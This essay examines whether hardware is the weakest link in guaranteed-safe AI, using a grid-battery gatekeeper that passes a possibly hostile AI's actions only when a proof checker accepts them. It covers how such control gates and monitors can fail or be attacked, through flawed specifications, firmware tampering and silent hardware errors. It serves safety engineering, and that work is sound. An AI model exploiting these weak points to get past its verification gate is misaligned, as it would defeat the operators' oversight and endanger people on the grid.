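# Is hardware the weakest link in guaranteed-safe AI?

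## What a guaranteed-safe AI claim rests on

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematical proof to keep powerful AI systems safe. Developers now judge such systems mostly by testing them on many inputs, and they train away any dangerous behaviour they find. But a test that finds no danger is little evidence about the inputs nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for the kind of assurance that engineers give for aircraft and nuclear plants: a stated limit on the chance of harm, with an argument that outsiders can inspect. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

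The paper is a position paper and claims no novelty for its architecture, which it traces to a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. It aims to combine several existing approaches into one research agenda for advanced AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned it into an engineering plan for a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop funding its own specialised AI and focus on general tools for proof. In May 2026, Ammann rewrote the programme's thesis, again under the title *Safeguarded AI*, judging international agreement on the original scheme less likely than before and making cybersecurity the initial focus. The architecture, which is what matters here, has not changed much.

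### Model, specification, verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that an output, or a whole system, meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI system is separate from all three. It may well have its own internal picture of the world, but nobody relies on it. Two of the paper's co-authors explained in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that the AI can be any black box because its proposals reach the world only through a "verification gate" made of the three components.

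Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee produced by these components. The guarantee may be a proof that the system meets the specification for every input, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, such as "at most a 1% chance that this part overheats". The weakest form they allow is an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value as the computer runs longer, so the estimate at any given moment could still be wrong. They add that the specification should encode the risks that society has decided to accept, and that the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, which is a very demanding condition.

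An appendix gives this definition in symbols. A policy π (the AI system's way of choosing) turns a history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed-safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) falls in a permitted range.

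The model returns a *set* of distributions because the modeller often does not know the odds. Nobody can say how likely a given household is to switch on its oven at six o'clock, but a model can allow for every household doing so. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by co-author Nora Ammann, relies heavily on this point. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague but can still be right. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows at least everything the real system can do. Whatever is safe in the model is therefore safe in reality.

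Likewise, a sound verifier never accepts a false claim. It may reject so many true claims that it is useless, but that does not make it dangerous in itself. The whole approach gives up some good actions in order to let no bad ones through.

### One decision at the gate

Electricity grids are a frequently proposed use for guaranteed-safe AI. Operators have to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* describes thousands of renewable sources, batteries and smart devices joining the network. In *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, Dalrymple put the cost of balancing the grid at around £3 billion a year, up from about half a billion a decade earlier. He thinks AI could move stored energy around far better, but that operators are right not to trust it with the job currently.

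So imagine an AI that commands large batteries on a grid. Between the AI and the batteries sits a gatekeeper, a component that lets an action through only after a proof checker has accepted the required proof. Call this arrangement the grid gatekeeper. Beside it runs a backup controller, simpler and more cautious than the AI, whose only task is to keep the grid stable. Let R be the set of grid states from which the backup controller can still do so. In Dalrymple's design the gatekeeper has to establish that the next state will very probably lie in R:

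for every distribution p in m(s, a): p(next state outside R) ≤ ε

Here ε is the risk the operator has agreed to accept at each step. In a version where the AI supplies the proof, one decision proceeds as follows.

1. Instruments report the present state s: frequency, power flows, the charge in each battery.
2. The AI proposes an action a, say "discharge 40 megawatts for the next four seconds", and attaches a proof that the inequality holds for s and a.
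3. The gatekeeper confirms that the proof concerns this action, this state and the agreed model and specification. A flawless proof of some other theorem is worth nothing.
4. The proof checker goes through the proof one inference at a time and accepts or rejects it.
5. If the checker accepts, the gatekeeper releases the command to the batteries. If the checker rejects, or no proof arrives in time, the gatekeeper drops the command and the backup controller takes over.

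The backup controller matters because a grid has no safe off state. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which can't be safely disabled at speed. The backup also lets the safety argument extend over time. If the grid starts in R, and each released action keeps it in R with high probability, then the backup can always take over from the state before a bad proposal. This follows by induction, and engineers can prove before deployment that the step-by-step check will have this effect.

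"High probability" has to be very high, though. A gatekeeper that decides every four seconds makes about 7.9 million decisions a year, so an ε of one in a million would permit nearly eight departures from R annually. If we add up the per-decision probabilities, keeping the yearly chance of a departure below one in a thousand requires an ε of about one in eight billion.

The scheme depends on proofs being routine to check, even when they are extremely hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Even if the AI that searched for the proof is inscrutable or hostile, its proof still has to pass that checker.

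Dalrymple said in the same interview that humans have to audit whether the theorem covers the safety properties that people care about in real life. They will not read the proofs, which may be enormous and which the machine may produce in real time.

### A promise with four ifs

Suppose the checker has accepted the proof about the 40 megawatts. What does anyone now know? The honest statement is a conditional:

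The action is safe, up to the stated risk ε, if the world model covers what the real grid can do, the specification captures what people mean by safety, the verifier is sound, and the machine executed everything correctly.

These premises form the assurance chain, the set of claims that must all be true for the guarantee to hold in the world. Each premise can be false while the proof remains accepted, which leaves four gaps.

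- The world-model gap: the model has the batteries responding within a fifth of a second, and a firmware update has made them slower.
- The specification gap: the specification limits frequency and leaves out the temperature of a transformer that is about to burn.
- The verifier gap: a bug in the proof checker lets through a proof of something false.
- The hardware gap: the design is right and the software is right, but the machine computes the wrong thing. Flip one bit in the binary number 40 and it becomes 104. If that happens after the check, the batteries receive a command that no proof ever covered.

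If a premise of the proof is false, the action may still be harmless, and the transformer may survive. But the proof no longer gives any reason to be confident of that, and because it was accepted, nobody has been warned.

Researchers in this field routinely state their results conditionally. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that the software around an AI agent has a safety property whatever actions the AI emits. The theorem depends on a proof that the running program matches its abstract model, and on an explicit assumption that events in the model correspond to effects outside it.

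The clearest list of assumptions comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Among other things, *What the Proofs Assume* lists that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it and that it stays within its operating conditions. The developers also assume that their proof software checked the proof correctly and that the axioms of its logic are consistent, but they worry much less about these. They advise readers with doubts to look at the assumptions about the kernel's surroundings, which "are much more likely to cause problems".

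Compared with that list, the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ omits the computer that runs the algorithm V. The statement in Ammann's thesis that any stored theorem will be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms" has a similar omission. The proponents do consider hardware, though. Although none of their three components includes the machine, Dalrymple and colleagues define the thing to be guaranteed as an AI agent together with "other physical, hardware, and software components", and they discuss provably compliant hardware as one route to the guarantee.

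Keeping hardware as a separate premise makes the guarantee's dependence on it visible. The gatekeeper's own processor is part of the world, so it could formally go in the world model, but in practice this would hide a circular argument, because a proof about a processor, checked on that same processor, is only as good as the processor. A separate premise also fits the way engineers build such guarantees in layers. Dalrymple explained in his interview that the proof about an operating system assumes that the processor meets its specification, and a proof about the processor assumes the physics of semiconductors. Each further proof moves the bottom assumption down a level, but some assumption about the physical world always remains.

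### A much smaller gate

The grid is hard to capture in a world model because it includes weather, ageing equipment and millions of people. Dalrymple and colleagues also list "low-hanging fruit", tasks that need no complex specification or modelling. One is a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials (the "login gate" below). Its specification fits in one sentence: no session opens unless someone has presented a valid credential. Its world model has to describe little more than the messages that can arrive and how the software responds to them. An AI could write the login code and the proof together, and the checker would then run once, before installation, rather than every four seconds.

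*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that AI agents might attack weaknesses in the systems where they run, which is a practical reason to want such gates. It recommends formal verification because a proof can remove a whole class of vulnerabilities, whereas a patch removes one instance, but it concedes that verification cannot eliminate every risk. The login gate, for example, would still admit a thief with a stolen password, because doing so satisfies the specification. Even with perfect code, the gate could also open when it shouldn't if the processor's behaviour departs from the description on which the proof relied.

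### What has to work, and how it fails

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the software and hardware that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. "Trusted" here means that people have to trust it, whether or not it deserves trust. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, uses the term a little differently, for the code that someone must verify before a security property holds, and regards shrinking it as the key to verifying systems of around a million lines. Even seL4 depends on parts that its proof does not cover. For the ARM version, the developers count about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of code that starts the kernel, in addition to the processor and memory.

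The grid gatekeeper's trusted computing base contains the processor and memory that run the proof checker, the electronics that carry the approved command to the battery, and the checker itself, unless someone has verified that too. The design is very attractive because this base excludes the AI, which is also why the remaining parts deserve suspicion.

Those parts can fail randomly or systematically. A random failure happens by physical chance in one device. The seL4 developers give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory, after which their proof's predictions no longer apply. A systematic failure comes from an error in design or reasoning and recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, a multiplication circuit might give the wrong answer for one particular pair of numbers in every chip of that model.

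Duplicating components protects well against random failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². Two independent checks that each go wrong one time in a million would go wrong together one time in a trillion. But a design error can make both components fail together. Two identical chips with the same faulty circuit give the same wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

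Dalrymple has suggested sending an encrypted copy of the proof to five computing clusters around the world, each running a different implementation of the proof checker. A cosmic ray in one cluster or a bug in one checker would then be harmless. A flaw in a processor design that all five share could still cause them all to err. The clusters also would not catch a specification that omits the transformer, because they would all correctly check a proof of the same inadequate theorem.

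## Three meanings of "weakest link"

Calling hardware the weakest link can mean that it is more likely than the other links to fail by chance, that it is the easiest link for an attacker to break, or that additional work on it would improve safety more than the same amount of work on any other link. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, hardware that rarely makes accidental errors may still be easy to sabotage.

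Economists use the phrase more narrowly. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the sum of many people's efforts, on the single best effort, or on the smallest effort. He uses "weakest link" only for the last kind. The assurance chain is roughly a weakest-link case against an attacker, because all four premises have to hold. But when failures happen by chance, the risks add up, and their sum matters more than the reliability of the weakest premise.

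### Failure by chance

Let p_i be the probability that gap i fails during some fixed period, say a year of running the grid gatekeeper. The guarantee survives the year only if no gap fails. If the gaps fail independently, the probability that they all hold is the product of the terms (1 − p_i), so the probability that at least one fails is

F = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Engineers call this a series system. When it is exposed to chance, every gap adds risk, so F is larger than the largest p_i. When the probabilities are small, F is very nearly their sum. By contrast, a steel chain under load is as strong as its weakest link, and the other links don't matter until someone replaces that one.

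With only two gaps, p = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, F = 1 − 0.99 × 0.999999 = 0.01000099. Removing the smaller gap entirely lowers F to 0.01, a cut of about 0.01%. Halving the larger gap lowers F to about 0.005001, a cut of about half. Even perfect hardware would therefore barely reduce F if hardware is the smaller gap, but if it is the larger one, only better hardware can reduce F substantially.

The standard tool for ranking components is Birnbaum importance, which *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) describes as the most popular measure for systems of this sort. It is the rate at which F rises as p_i rises:

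∂F/∂p_i = Π over j≠i of (1 − p_j)

PTC's software manual *Birnbaum Importance Measure* explains the measure more intuitively, as the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where this one event decides the outcome. In a series system, this is the probability that no other gap causes a failure.

The gap with p = 0.01 has a Birnbaum importance of 0.999999, and the gap with p = 0.000001 has an importance of 0.99. The two values are nearly equal, even though the first gap is ten thousand times more likely to fail, because the formula for gap i does not include p_i. If the guarantee needs every premise, the failure of any premise breaks the guarantee, however unlikely that failure is.

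Every gap in a good chain has high Birnbaum importance, so having it is weak support for calling hardware the weakest link. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists several alternatives, including improvement potential, which is how much safer the system would become if one component were perfect. In the series case, this is p_i times the Birnbaum importance, or about 0.01 for the larger gap and about 0.000001 for the smaller. These values match the result of removing each gap in turn.

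### Where the next pound goes

Improvement potential still leaves out cost. Let c_i be the money or labour spent on gap i. The safety that one more unit buys there is

−(∂F/∂p_i)(dp_i/dc_i)

and effort should go wherever this is largest. The minus sign is there because effort lowers p_i. Since Birnbaum importance is close to 1 for both gaps, the ranking depends almost entirely on dp_i/dc_i, that is, on how much each probability falls per unit of cost.

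PTC's manual therefore recommends the Birnbaum ranking for cases where every component takes the same effort to improve. Often the effort differs. PTC gives the example of a turbine blade, which is likely to be much more expensive to improve slightly than an O-ring, and adds that a given component usually gets more expensive to improve as it gets more reliable.

Suppose £100,000 of expert review would halve the larger gap in the example, lowering F by 0.005. Removing the smaller gap would lower F by about 0.000001, roughly five thousand times less, so it is the better use of money only if it costs less than about £20. But if the experts have run out of ideas and another £100,000 of review would not reduce the larger gap, the money is best spent on the smaller gap, even though it is far from the most likely to fail. An operator in that position might do better to leave the gatekeeper switched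 off.

Because of diminishing returns, the largest remaining gap in a well-run project may be as large as it should be. Suppose every h_i pounds spent on gap i halves its remaining size, p_i. The return on the next pound is then proportional to p_i/h_i, and a sensible budget keeps spending until that ratio is the same for every gap. A gap that costs ten times as much to halve as another should therefore end up ten times as large. This means that finding the largest gap is not enough to show where the next pound should go. For the four real gaps, that depends on costs as well as on the evidence about each.

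### The attacker's minimum

A fault that almost never occurs by chance can be easy for an attacker to trigger. The multiplication circuit described earlier gives a wrong answer for one particular pair of numbers. If the numbers are 64 bits long, there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer multiplying random numbers would in practice never encounter the bad one. An attacker who knows the pair and can choose the inputs needs only one attempt. Conversely, cosmic rays may flip bits fairly often in a large enough memory and still be useless to an attacker who can't direct them.

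For an attacker, then, the relevant quantity is the cost k_i of breaking gap i on purpose. One broken gap is enough, so the cost of defeating the guarantee is

K = min over i of k_i

Only work on the cheapest gap helps against this attacker, whereas work on any gap helps somewhat against chance. Suppose that breaking the grid gatekeeper's hardware would cost £2 million, while slipping altered firmware into the batteries, so that the world model no longer describes them, would cost £50,000. Hardening the hardware until it costs £3 million to break leaves K at £50,000. Raising the cost of the firmware attack by £100,000 raises K by the same amount, and this continues until the firmware attack also costs £2 million. Better hardware becomes worth paying for only at that point, and only if the defender keeps raising the cost of the firmware attack too.

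The formula assumes that the attacker knows the prices and can break each gap separately. Real attacks often combine several cheap steps, so the defender has to add up the cost of the steps in each route and take the lowest total. The attacker's identity also matters, because a price of £2 million will put off a vandal but not a government. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of the adversaries to be other AI systems, and warn that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

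*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, a paper on the economics of security, adds a "weakest target" game to Varian's three cases, to cover threats ranging from insiders to aggressive worms. In this game, the attacker hits the least protected of many separate targets, and the rest may escape. Twenty grid operators, each with a different gatekeeper, might be in that position. A single gatekeeper is different because its guarantee depends on closing all four gaps, so a successful attack through any one of them defeats the whole guarantee.

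### Where the chain picture breaks down

The series formula assumed independence, which is rarely true. For example, a team that misunderstands how the grid behaves may write both a bad world model and a bad specification. But dependence between the gaps matters little for a chain, because F always lies between the largest p_i and the sum of them all. In the two-gap example, that range is 0.01 to 0.010001. Shared causes can lower F, because fewer years have a failure when failures coincide.

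The effect is reversed with redundant components. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system that fails only if both of its channels fail. Experiments have shown that even independently written programs do not fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is more likely to have been a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

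Their own proposal came out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The main channel there has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to call it faultless. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design contains no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply two different things: the probability P_A that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and the probability P_B that the simple channel is imperfect. They pessimistically assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. Whether the backup has any fault is a fixed fact about its design, so a hard demand cannot make it more or less likely. What can still connect the two is a mistake above both channels, such as a misread safety requirement. They give that a probability C of its own, and the bound becomes

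P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

With Littlewood and Rushby's illustrative values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both channels improve to 10⁻⁴, their product drops to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays at about 10⁻⁵, and C accounts for 99.9% of it. C is then the weakest link, although it is not one of the system's components. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as the assessors' acknowledgement that some top-level doubt always remains.

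Redundancy also lowers a component's Birnbaum importance. If the gatekeeper runs two proof checkers and a false proof must pass both, each checker matters only when the other fails. If each checker fails independently one time in a thousand, its importance falls from close to 1 to about 0.001. A flaw in a processor design that both checkers share still has an importance close to 1.

Monitors also make the system less like a chain. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues include runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold and trigger a backup if they don't. A monitor on the grid could time the batteries and switch to the backup controller when they respond more slowly than the model allows. A wrong world model would then do harm only if the monitor also missed the problem. Littlewood and Rushby bound the failure rate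 of such a system by M + F_A × P_B, where F_A is the failure rate of the main system, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from parts that both share, such as sensors. If P_B is 10⁻³, the monitor removes 99.9% of the risk not included in M.

A simple monitor can add a lot of safety, but only if it checks for the right condition. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered physically implausible, so it treated the data as faulty and reset the electronics. The data were correct, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified. A monitor over the world model therefore narrows one gap but introduces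 another, since the monitor's own specification may be wrong.

### Frequency and doubt

So far p_i has stood for two different things. One is a failure frequency, such as how often a memory chip loses a bit, which engineers can measure by watching enough chips. The other is how likely someone thinks it is that a claim is false. The claim "this specification captures what people mean by safety" is either true or false, so a 1% chance of its being false describes what that person knows rather than how often the claim fails. Littlewood and Rushby call the two kinds aleatory uncertainty ("in the world") and epistemic uncertainty ("about the world").

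The difference has large practical effects. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and conclude that a policy proved safe in the model will be safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a gatekeeper that decides every four seconds, with ε at one in a million, the lower bound on the probability of a safe year is only about 0.04%. If instead the model is either right all year or wrong all year, and the engineers put the chance that it is wrong at one in a million, the lower bound is 99.9999%. But if the model is wrong, it is wrong at every step, in every gatekeeper that uses it.

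A single specification is either right or wrong, so the probability that it is right needs interpreting. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) discusses Littlewood's idea of a "probability of perfection". Perfect software never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. This is a stronger property than correctness, because software can fully meet its requirements even if those requirements are wrong. One way to interpret the probability is as the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same task. In practice, an assessor has to state a degree of belief. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim as a subjective estimate of the probability that it is true.

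Engineers accept such subjective numbers because testing can't confirm failure rates as low as they need. According to Rushby, testing can establish rates down to about 10⁻⁴, but critical aircraft functions need about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and he cites a calculation that a suitable test campaign could take 114,000 years. The belief still bounds the frequency. Perfect software never fails, so the probability of failure on a demand cannot exceed the probability of imperfection.

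A guaranteed-safe AI claim contains numbers of both kinds. The risk ε is part of what the checker proved, and the doubts about the four premises stand outside the proof. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety arguments, draws the same line between a claim that contains a number and an absolute claim that people hold with a certain confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two as follows:

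R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

Here P_ok is the probability that the safety argument is right, R_ok the risk if it is, and R_not-ok the risk if it isn't. Suppose the proof limits the yearly risk to one in a thousand, the engineers are 99% confident in the four premises, and the risk without a valid argument is one in ten. Then R is about 0.002, twice the proof's limit. Reducing ε to zero would still leave about half of that risk.

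Rushby made an early attempt to estimate how much each source of doubt contributes to the total doubt in a formal verification. His largest worry is that someone has formalised the requirements or assumptions wrongly. His second is incompleteness, which includes the possibility that the machine running the program departs from what the proof assumed. His third, much smaller, is an unsound verifier. He thinks an assessor could reduce the first two doubts to about 10⁻⁴ each and the third to 10⁻⁵. These add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about double his target of 10⁻⁴, though he offers only orders of magnitude. He bases the ranking on personal experience, not on counted failures.

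Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and found that many give absurd results. In one of their examples, an argument has nineteen strong parts and one very weak part, yet the calculated confidence remains high. If each strong part has, say, 99% confidence and the weak one has 50%, averaging gives about 97%, which hides the weakest link, while multiplying gives 41%.

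Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a reviewer should reject an argument with such a weak part before calculating anything. They no longer recommend multiplication for general use, since it makes almost any long argument look hopeless, but they keep it for arguments in which each claim builds on the ones before it and all of them are needed. Their example is a promise to take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. Someone has to detect an attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system. Confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps multiplies to about 22% for the whole promise. The four premises of a guaranteed-safe AI claim form this kind of argument, so the series formula suits them, with doubts in place of frequencies.

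Even then, the result is more useful for comparison than as an absolute figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's own view that the absolute values carry little significance, but are useful for comparing arguments and finding where more effort would help. Such values are weak support for a claim that a gatekeeper is 99.97% safe, but they are good enough to rank gaps if the differences are large. For example, if one assessor puts the specification gap at 1% and another puts it at 5%, but both put the verifier gap below 0.01%, they still agree that the specification gap is larger.

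Investigation also affects doubt differently from a failure rate. More testing of a memory chip gives a better estimate of its failure rate without changing the rate. A review of a specification may find an error, which raises the probability that the specification is wrong to 100%. The project is still safer, because someone can now repair the specification or cancel the deployment. If an attacker finds the error first, the attacker has a way in while the operator still has a 1% doubt.

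The hardware gap contains both kinds of uncertainty, since random bit flips occur at some frequency and we can't be sure whether a design fault is present. Littlewood and Rushby left random hardware failures out of their calculations because they considered them small compared with design faults and better understood by engineers. They were writing about systems like the one at Sizewell B, whose main channel tests its own hardware extensively. Whether the same holds for processors running a proof checker depends on how often they silently compute a wrong answer.

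## How often hardware computes wrongly by accident

If a processor stops, the grid gatekeeper suffers little harm because the backup controller takes over. Silent data corruption is worse, because the hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error and the program continues as if the result were right. A proof checker running on such hardware could accept a proof that it should have rejected.

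### Particles, defects, wear and design errors

*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford and Google paper on testing servers, divides the physical causes into transient and permanent faults. A transient fault occurs when a particle, such as a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, releases charge in the silicon and flips a bit. The chip is unharmed, and repeating the computation a moment later gives the right result.

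Permanent faults can come from manufacturing defects or ageing. A manufacturing defect affects one particular chip and may start to cause errors only after weeks or months of use. Ageing wears out sound chips too, so designers leave safety margins in voltage and speed. A defect falls between the random and systematic failures described earlier, because it arises by chance in one chip but can then make that chip repeat the same error.

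A design error affects every chip of that model. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly. Five entries were missing from a table in the division circuit, so dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once every 24 days for a heavy spreadsheet user. The estimates differed because the companies made different assumptions about the divisions users would perform.

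Chipmakers now publish lists of design errors, called errata, for each processor. They can fix some with updates to the processor's internal code, but leave others unfixed for the life of the model. One erratum in Intel's Skylake processors affected short loops that used certain registers while two threads shared a core. It caused random crashes for programmers using OCaml, the language in which the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) is written. A crash would only have interrupted a proof check, but Intel described the erratum's possible effects only as unpredictable behaviour.

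Engineers protect memory much better than arithmetic. Error-correcting memory typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which let the hardware locate and correct one flipped bit, or detect two but not correct them. But if a circuit adds two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong sum without detecting an error. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) notes that caches usually have such codes, whereas arithmetic units have little or no protection because checking every operation would slow them down.

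Wrong results usually don't look wrong, either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced infinity or "not a number", the values that software most easily recognises as faulty.

### What Google, Meta and Alibaba found

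The standard unit for failure rates is the FIT, one failure per billion device-hours. A chip with a rate of 1,000 FIT fails once per million hours on average, or about once in 114 years. Nobody can measure such a rate on one chip, so the evidence comes from companies that run very large numbers of them.

*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) described what Google called "mercurial" cores, which had passed their manufacturing tests but sometimes computed wrongly, often with no other symptom. Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* (2021) relays a case from one of Google's engineers in which a core encrypted data incorrectly, so that only the same core could decrypt it.

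Meta found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One processor sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by particles. If so, particles are a minor part of the problem, though these figures are shares of devices, not hourly rates.

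Alibaba published the most precise early count of processors that give silent errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, ran 633 test programs on more than a million processors over 32 months. They found silent errors in 3.61 of every 10,000 processors, and the manufacturer confirmed the faults. Newer designs were no better than older ones. When they repeated tests that faulty processors had failed, errors occurred at rates from once in 100 minutes to hundreds of times a minute.

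Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report later, worse figures from Google in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent errors. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven platforms, with no clear improvement over four generations. They also measured how often known bad chips err, which earlier studies of whole fleets had mostly left out. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours on two CPU platforms, or about one per chip every 51 days. It was 916,000 for defective machine-learning accelerators running real training jobs.

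The companies report very different rates of catching bad chips in advance. Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before putting them into production. On one widely used Google platform, a few days of testing after installation caught only 12% of the defective machines. Crash records, suspicious events and further tests exposed most of the others, and checks in users' own software exposed the last 10%. Part of the difference probably comes from how faults were counted. Alibaba's rate covers only what its test programs could find, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some faults escaped those tests and later disrupted services. An operator who tests a gatekeeper's processor for a week therefore can't assume that it is sound.

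### Rates on AI accelerators

Training a large language model occupies thousands of accelerators for months, which makes it a good way to detect rare faults. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions, a figure that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) repeats. Meta attributed six of these interruptions to silent data corruption, according to Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. Over about 21 million GPU-hours, that is roughly 280 FIT, but the log can include only errors that were noticed. Google estimated one silent-corruption event every week or two when training its Gemini models.

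In July 2026, engineers at ByteDance and their university colleagues published *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026), which reports measurements from a system built to find the unnoticed errors. Training already performs some calculations twice, so the software compares short fingerprints of the two results. It checks a sample of other calculations with checksums, and when a checksum looks suspicious, it repeats the calculation to confirm the error. In 35 million GPU-hours, the team found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about 510 FIT. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, so counting visible failures alone would have given a rate of about 86 FIT.

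| Measurement | Basis | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 log, as cited by Ma and colleagues | 6 interruptions in 21 million GPU-hours | 280 FIT |
| ByteDance training, Lei and colleagues | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | 510 FIT |
| Google CPUs, Mitra and colleagues | 1 chip in 1,000 defective, each at 820,000 FIT | 820 FIT |

The three rates count different things. One ByteDance incident may contain many wrong numbers, and the Google figure is based on the median bad chip rather than the average. A few very bad chips could raise the true average far above 820. Still, the figures differ by at most a factor of three, and 1,000 FIT is a reasonable round number for ordinary data-centre hardware in 2026.

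Operators can lower the rate by removing bad chips. ByteDance found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. But operators have to keep checking, because some faults appear later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, and found that 40% of the faults appeared about a year after deployment, which they attribute to gradual wear from heavy computation. Mitra and colleagues usually see faults emerge much earlier in a chip's life than wear would explain, and they attribute these to defects that were present from the start and grew worse.

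The usual hardware health indicators did not reveal these faults. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in clock speeds, temperature limits or device status. They also found no link between silent errors and the error counts from error-correcting memory. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory, which the correction hardware should have caught.

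### From a wrong number to a wrong "accept"

A silent error in a gatekeeper matters if it makes the checker accept a proof it should reject, because that could release a dangerous command. Most silent errors would not do this. Some would change a number that the checker never uses again, and others would only make it reject a valid proof.

Suppose that the checker's processors have a silent error rate of 1,000 FIT, that each check takes one second, that one silent error in 1,000 flips the verdict, and that the system runs a million checks a day. Then:

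errors per second = 1,000 ÷ 10⁹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

wrong verdicts per check = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³

wrong verdicts per year = 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ × 10⁶ × 365 ≈ 10⁻⁴

That is about one wrong verdict in 10,000 years. The grid gatekeeper decides only once every four seconds, so on the same assumptions it would give about two wrong verdicts in a million years. Its operator wanted the chance of leaving the recoverable states to be below one in a thousand per year, and accidental hardware error would account for about 0.2% of that limit.

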